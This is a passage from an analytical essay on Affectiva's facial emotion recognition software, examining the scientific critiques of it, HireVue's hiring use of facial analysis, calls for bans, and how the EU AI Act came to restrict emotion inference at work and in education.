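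*Face Value* says that analysts supply the context, because they know whether a scene is meant to be funny and often have survey answers and figures from other viewers in the same country. That is a good answer for advertising research, but it doesn't help a developer who builds Affectiva's joy score into an app. For cars, Affectiva began to build context into the system itself. El Kaliouby told New Scientist that it was learning to detect whether a driver was holding a phone or children were fighting in the back seat.

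Barrett and her co-authors had also recommended combining signals, but Barrett wants far more than Affectiva has described. She told IEEE EMBS that a system would have to measure inside the body and perhaps the brain, for long enough to learn one individual's "vocabulary of expressions". She also thinks that the body and voice, like the face, have no fixed meanings. All of them "have relational meaning", she says in an article that the Association for Psychological Science excerpts. A system that adds a standard angry voice to a standard angry face would therefore repeat the mistake of assuming fixed meanings. In 2019 Affectiva told The Washington Post that it was trying to integrate tone and gait, but the toolkit that Bishay and colleagues described three years later still worked from the face and head.

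### A peak of smiles

Affectiva's first product, as el Kaliouby described it to Fridman, avoided much of this difficulty by looking at audiences. When many viewers smile at the same moment, she said, they are probably smiling at something in the video. She also said that a peak in smiling does not mean the viewers are happy inside: "They're just laughing at content."

A hypothetical example shows why the peak is easier to interpret than any one face. Suppose 500 people watch an advertisement at home, and at any given second 5 percent of them are smiling for unrelated reasons, such as a text message. The number of these smiles will usually stay between about 20 and 30, because the viewers' private reasons for smiling rarely coincide. If a joke makes another 50 people smile, the total rises to about 75, far outside the usual range. The advertisement is the one thing all the viewers share, so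 it almost certainly caused the increase. But about a third of the people smiling at that second are still smiling for unrelated reasons, and nobody can tell from a viewer's face whether the joke caused the smile.

Pooling removes only the errors that differ from one viewer to the next. If a scene makes the whole audience smile with embarrassment, the peak is just as tall as it would be if they were amused. Knowing the content helps tell the two apart, so the second and third defences work best together.

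The advertising studies offer some support. In the large Affectiva-supported study that Gratch discusses, the models predicted liking best for ads that were meant to be amusing. All the viewers came from the United States, Britain, Germany or France, so Gratch doubts that anyone can assume the models would work elsewhere. Küster and colleagues describe other research in which viewers who smiled a moderate amount were more inclined to buy than those who smiled very little or a great deal. Humour also seemed to help more after the brand appeared than before. A company that only counted smiles would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

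Affectiva also claims that the expressions it measures are linked to sales, memory and how widely an advertisement spreads online. Smart Eye's *The Validity of Facial Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2023), a podcast episode in the company's defence, lists several such studies, at least two of them co-written by el Kaliouby. Independent replications would carry more weight, though her co-authorship is no reason to dismiss the studies. Küster and colleagues still considered it an open question how well automatically measured expressions predict what people actually buy.

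They also make the best argument for this use of the software. If a pattern of smiles and frowns correctly predicts which product people choose, it may not matter whether a given smile came from an emotion, concentration or politeness. The argument holds, but it makes emotion labels such as "joy" unnecessary, because an advertiser who wants to predict sales only needs to know which expressions people made and what they bought afterwards. The success also doesn't carry over to individuals. Küster and colleagues call the detection of unhappy shoppers in stores "vastly premature, if not downright unethical".

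### The politeness smile

El Kaliouby gave The Washington Post an example of what more diverse data can do. Several years before the review, a client complained that Affectiva's software was not producing results for advertisements in China. Many viewers were giving a subtle "politeness smile" that the software had trouble recognising because it had had too little training on faces from the region. Affectiva responded with benchmarks for each culture, and by 2019 it was training its systems on more than 8 million faces from 87 countries.

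On The Brainfluence Podcast the following year, she told a different story about China, or perhaps another part of the same one. Viewers there had watched advertisements with a moderator or stranger in the room, and their responses were "just flat all the time". When Affectiva changed the setting, their expressions were as intense as those of Americans. Changing who was in the room produced an improvement that more training data would not have, as one would expect if Barrett is right about context.

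Of the review's three problems, diverse data mainly helps with generalizability. A benchmark lets Affectiva compare a Japanese viewer with other Japanese viewers instead of with Egyptians, whom el Kaliouby describes as much more expressive. National benchmarks matter even for countries that seem alike. She told the podcast that American women smiled 40 percent more than American men, while the gap was 25 percent in France and Germany and not statistically significant in Britain. But a benchmark only corrects for how much people in a country usually move their faces, and can't show that a given movement means the same thing in different countries.

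A larger collection of faces wouldn't improve reliability, because people who feel something and show nothing will be just as blank in it. Specificity could get worse, because software that gets better at detecting polite smiles will report more joy that isn't there, unless it also learns to tell polite smiles from happy ones. To teach it the difference, Affectiva would need to know what the people in its videos felt. It sometimes asks them, and their answers would do more to meet Barrett's criticism than several million more faces.

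## The call for a ban, and el Kaliouby's case for limits on use

In December 2019, five months after the review, the AI Now Institute published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that regulators ban affect recognition in "important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities". Affect recognition is AI Now's term for software said to detect emotions, personality, mental health or other inner states, so the term covers more than Affectiva's products. AI Now's four examples of such decisions were whom to interview or hire, what to charge for insurance, how much pain a patient is in, and how well a student is doing at school.

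That ban would not have covered advertising research or drowsiness alarms. But AI Now also told companies to stop deploying the technology until regulators had acted. Taken literally, this would have halted most of Affectiva's business until the ban took effect, when most of it could have resumed.

AI Now relied heavily on the review for its scientific case. It also cited Lauren Rhue, who had run 400 photographs of professional basketball players through emotion recognition software from Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++. Both programs gave the black players more negative scores on average. In its pages on affect recognition, AI Now discussed companies including Kairos, Amazon and HireVue, but not Affectiva.

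The AI Now Institute had criticised Affectiva by name a year earlier, in its *AI Now Report 2018*, over the company's promise to make driving safer by monitoring the emotions of drivers and passengers. AI Now saw "little evidence" that such systems work across different people, contexts and cultures, and wanted the use of affect recognition "severely restricted". The review had not yet been published, so AI Now relied on earlier work by Barrett and other critics of Ekman.

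### HireVue

Much of the argument about hiring concerned HireVue, which sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video. In 2014 it launched a system that used facial expressions, tone of voice and other signals to compare applicants with a client's top performers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (Crawford, 2021), an Atlantic essay adapted from her book *Atlas of AI*. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald, HireVue's Nathan Mondragon said that facial action units could make up 29 percent of an applicant's score. The applicant's words and voice made up the rest.

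HireVue tailored the test to a job by first giving it to the client's current employees, both good and bad performers. As with predicting sales, the software doesn't need emotion labels, because it only has to find which facial movements are associated with good work. But it can't average over a panel, and an applicant may lose the interview because of one low score. If a firm's best salespeople happen to share a background and a way of smiling, the software may also favour applicants who smile as they do.

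Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, told The Washington Post (2019) that HireVue's system was "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate". The company's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, called such criticism uninformed. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that applicants could not see their scores or learn how HireVue had calculated them.

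HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021. EPIC (2021) presented the change as a response to its complaint and to public outcry. HireVue said that software had become so much better at analysing language that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Both explanations may be true. Maurer (2021) reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the feature was not worth the concern it caused. HireVue had a commercial interest in finding that faces predicted job performance, so its finding that they added little to the applicant's words is strong evidence against the feature.

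HireVue at first kept analysing applicants' tone of voice, but it now says in *Our science* that it analyses only the transcript of what they say. Other vendors have moved towards emotion recognition. SHRM's *The Rise and Risks of Using Emotion Detection in Interviews* (2025) describes it as a tool that recruiters are still adopting.

HireVue may have scored applicants with Affectiva's software, but the link is unproven. Business Insider's *I tried the software that uses AI to scan job applicants* reports that HireVue used "licensed facial recognition software" on applicants, without naming the supplier. Affectiva is an obvious candidate. Its *Watch this AI platform assess Trump's and Clinton's emotional intelligence* confirms that HireVue used Affectiva's technology to analyse the three presidential debates of 2016, which proves that the companies worked together, but not that Affectiva's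 scores ever counted towards a job application.

### Crawford's argument

Crawford begins with Ekman's fieldwork in Papua New Guinea. She writes that he arrived in 1967 with flash cards and a theory to confirm, and that he chose the Fore because he had heard how isolated they were. She draws on the historian of science Ruth Leys, who found the method circular. In Leys's account, Ekman assumed that his photographs of posed faces showed basic emotions free of cultural influence, then used other people's labels for those photographs to demonstrate that the emotions were universal.

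The objection is fair when applied to the photographs, but weaker against Ekman's videos of the Fore making their own faces, because he had not selected those expressions from a set of Western poses.

Crawford argues that engineers adopted Ekman's theory, despite the weak evidence for it, because it suited their tools. A classifier needs a fixed set of categories and many examples of each. Ekman's six emotions supplied the categories, and software could apply them to millions of people as long as it ignored context. If anger had no characteristic expression, engineers would have nothing to label. Crawford's explanation of why the theory spread is plausible, but a convenient theory can still be true, so the case against it has to rest on studies like those in the review.

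She also sees a revival of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from facial features. AI Now had drawn the same parallel in 2018 and pointed to physiognomy's part in scientific racism. Physiognomists claimed to find permanent traits in the shape of a face, whereas Affectiva scores passing movements, so the comparison is weak for a program that detects someone laughing at an advertisement. It is much stronger for one that analyzes an applicant's face for a few minutes and estimates "emotional intelligence" or "social aptitudes", two of the qualities that EPIC says HireVue claimed to assess.

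Crawford calls Affectiva perhaps the largest of the emotion recognition start-ups. She notes that workers based mainly in Cairo labelled its videos by hand, and that other companies licensed its products for purposes including assessing job candidates and checking whether students were paying attention. She objects more to how the scores are used once Affectiva has sold the software than to any particular score.

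In *Time to regulate AI that interprets human emotions* (Nature, 2021), Kate Crawford discusses 4 Little Trees, a product developed in Hong Kong that Affectiva did not make. It assigns emotions to children as they do their classwork, gauges their motivation and forecasts their grades. She compares such tools to the polygraph, which American agencies used for decades despite inconsistent results, and to medicines, which companies must test before they sell them.

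### If the software were perfect

If a system always identified correctly what a person felt, several of Crawford's objections would no longer apply. It would not wrongly score black faces as angrier than white ones, or label a bored pupil as sad. The comparison with medicines would then favour the manufacturer, who could submit the results for approval.

A perfectly accurate system would strengthen Crawford's other objections. She writes of companies extracting more about people than they choose to reveal, and such a system would extract the most. An applicant who dislikes the interviewer, or a pupil who is afraid of the teacher, has good reason to hide it. In 2018 AI Now raised similar concerns about a system that the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota had considered, which would have used a webcam to show teachers their students' emotional states. AI Now asked how a student could contest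 the result and whether anyone had told the students about the pilot, and those questions would remain even if the system were more accurate.

Crawford combines scientific objections with objections about privacy and power, but her remedy addresses only the scientific ones. In Nature she asks for "legislative protection from unproven uses" in education, health care, employment and criminal justice. Such a law would stop protecting people once someone proved that the software worked. AI Now's recommendation has the same gap, because it bases the ban on the contested science. If privacy and power are also reasons for a ban, as Crawford and AI Now argue, the ban should not expire when accuracy improves.

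Kerry McInerney and Os Keyes make an argument that depends even less on accuracy. In *The Infopolitics of feeling* (2024), they closely read el Kaliouby's memoir, *Girl Decoded*, and argue that it presents her as the ideal emotional person, in contrast to two figures whom technology must cure, "the unfeeling autist and the inscrutable Oriental". In their view, Affectiva's software encodes one culturally approved way of showing emotion and treats people who show it differently as deficient.

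In The Good Robot's *Hot take does AI know how you feel*, McInerney describes a friend who stands through concerts with his arms crossed and never smiles. He had warned her beforehand that he would be enjoying himself. Software that learned his habits could recognize that he was happy, but McInerney argues that he shouldn't have to look happy, or explain himself to a machine, for others to accept that he is.

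The argument about autism is serious. El Kaliouby began with a device to help autistic people read others' faces, which places the problem in the autistic person and leaves everyone else's habits alone. McInerney and Keyes call this kind of help "curative violence," a phrase they take from the scholar Eunjung Kim. The phrase seems too strong for a device that an autistic adult chooses to wear and can take off, but less so when parents or a school have made the choice for a child.

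The evidence on China is mixed. El Kaliouby blamed the flat responses there on the test setting, an explanation that contradicts the stereotype of the "inscrutable Oriental". But she measured success against Americans' expressions, the sort of norm McInerney and Keyes object to. A close reading of a memoir also cannot establish how the software treats Chinese or autistic faces; that would require testing it on those groups.

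### El Kaliouby's limits

El Kaliouby does not seem to have replied to AI Now or Crawford directly, so this account of her position relies on her memoir, talks and interviews, some of which predate the 2019 report. She holds that the technology is neutral and that people decide whether it does good or harm. She wants people to opt in, knowing what a company is collecting and why. She considers biased data more dangerous than the hostile machines of science fiction, and thinks companies should turn some customers away.

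El Kaliouby can point to an offer that Affectiva turned down in 2011, when it was running short of money. The venture arm of an intelligence agency offered about $40 million if the company would turn to security and surveillance. By her account, Affectiva refused because people under surveillance have not consented. The sum was large for a company of its size, more than half of what Smart Eye later paid for all of Affectiva. The refusal came eight years before AI Now called for a ban, so that call cannot have prompted it.

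She also describes acting against a customer's wishes over bias. *How to Humanize Technology and Mitigate Bias in AI* (Hendrick, 2020) reports an example she gave at a University of Virginia event a year after AI Now's report. A luxury carmaker once sent Affectiva a set of test data in which everyone had blond hair and blue eyes, and Affectiva sent it back with a reminder that "your drivers don't all look like this". This is a sensible response to the kind of failure that Rhue found, but it doesn't address whether the carmaker should be scoring its drivers' emotions at all.

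Consent works well for Affectiva's original business, because people who refuse to be filmed watching advertisements lose only a small payment. It works badly where one side has power over the other, as in hiring, where an applicant who refuses the camera may lose the job. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2020 requires employers to tell applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent, but it does not require them to offer another kind of interview to anyone who refuses. In a 2019 British survey cited by the Partnership on AI, only 4 percent of people approved of analysing applicants' faces for personality and mood, which suggests that most applicants who consent would prefer not to be analysed.

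El Kaliouby and AI Now both oppose covert surveillance, and neither objects to a paid panel of viewers. But el Kaliouby mostly describes limits that a company sets for itself, while AI Now wants regulators to set them for everyone. A company's refusal binds only that company, and only for as long as its owners agree. The agency with $40 million to spend could have gone to a competitor. Affectiva also sold a software kit to outside developers. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it doesn't let Affectiva see what each developer does.

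The difference matters most in hiring. Applicants to a HireVue client knew they were on camera, so a strict opt-in rule could have allowed what AI Now wanted to prohibit. The markets el Kaliouby is best known for refusing are surveillance, security and lie detection, but in 2016 Affectiva lent its technology to a hiring company and publicised the result.

Some of the people closest to the technology now support legal limits on it. Crawford reports in her Nature article that Picard expressed support for regulation in 2020. Ekman now regards emotion recognition as a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*.

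### What companies and lawmakers did

Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition service in June 2022. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. Microsoft said it might still use the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

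The European Union eventually went further, although the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed no ban on emotion recognition in offices or schools. An article in TIME that August criticized the draft and noted a call in a Brookings publication for a ban on police use. The final Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, "workplace" includes recruitment, so an employer in the EU may not score an applicant's enthusiasm from a video of their face, even with the applicant's consent.

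The 2019 review's influence shows in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. There the legislators list the technology's main shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and her colleagues identified the same three problems, in the same order and nearly the same words. The review's evidence was about faces, but the ban also covers emotions inferred from voice and other bodily data. In the same recital, the legislators also cite the imbalance of power at work and in education and the intrusiveness of the systems, so a more accurate product would not remove the whole justification for the ban.

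The Act also adopts a distinction that el Kaliouby has long made. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. So the definition covers a joy score but not a smile score, even if Affectiva's software computes one almost entirely from the other. A company that really is "not in the business" of identifying feelings could avoid many of the Act's obligations by dropping the emotion labels.

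Under the Act, fatigue and pain are physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover systems like Affectiva's that detect when a driver is falling asleep. For the same reason, it does not cover patient pain assessments, one of AI Now's four examples. It also does not cover insurance pricing, because it applies only to work and education.

Outside those two settings, emotion recognition is legal in the EU but classed as "high-risk", so it is subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states both backed that date, so in late 2026 they still appear to be a year away. A separate duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions still applies from August 2026.

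A system that classifies the driver of a family car as "angry or surprised", as Smart Eye's marketing suggests, would come under these rules, not the ban. If an employer used the same system to monitor a lorry driver, it would be illegal unless the employer could show that it was there for safety.
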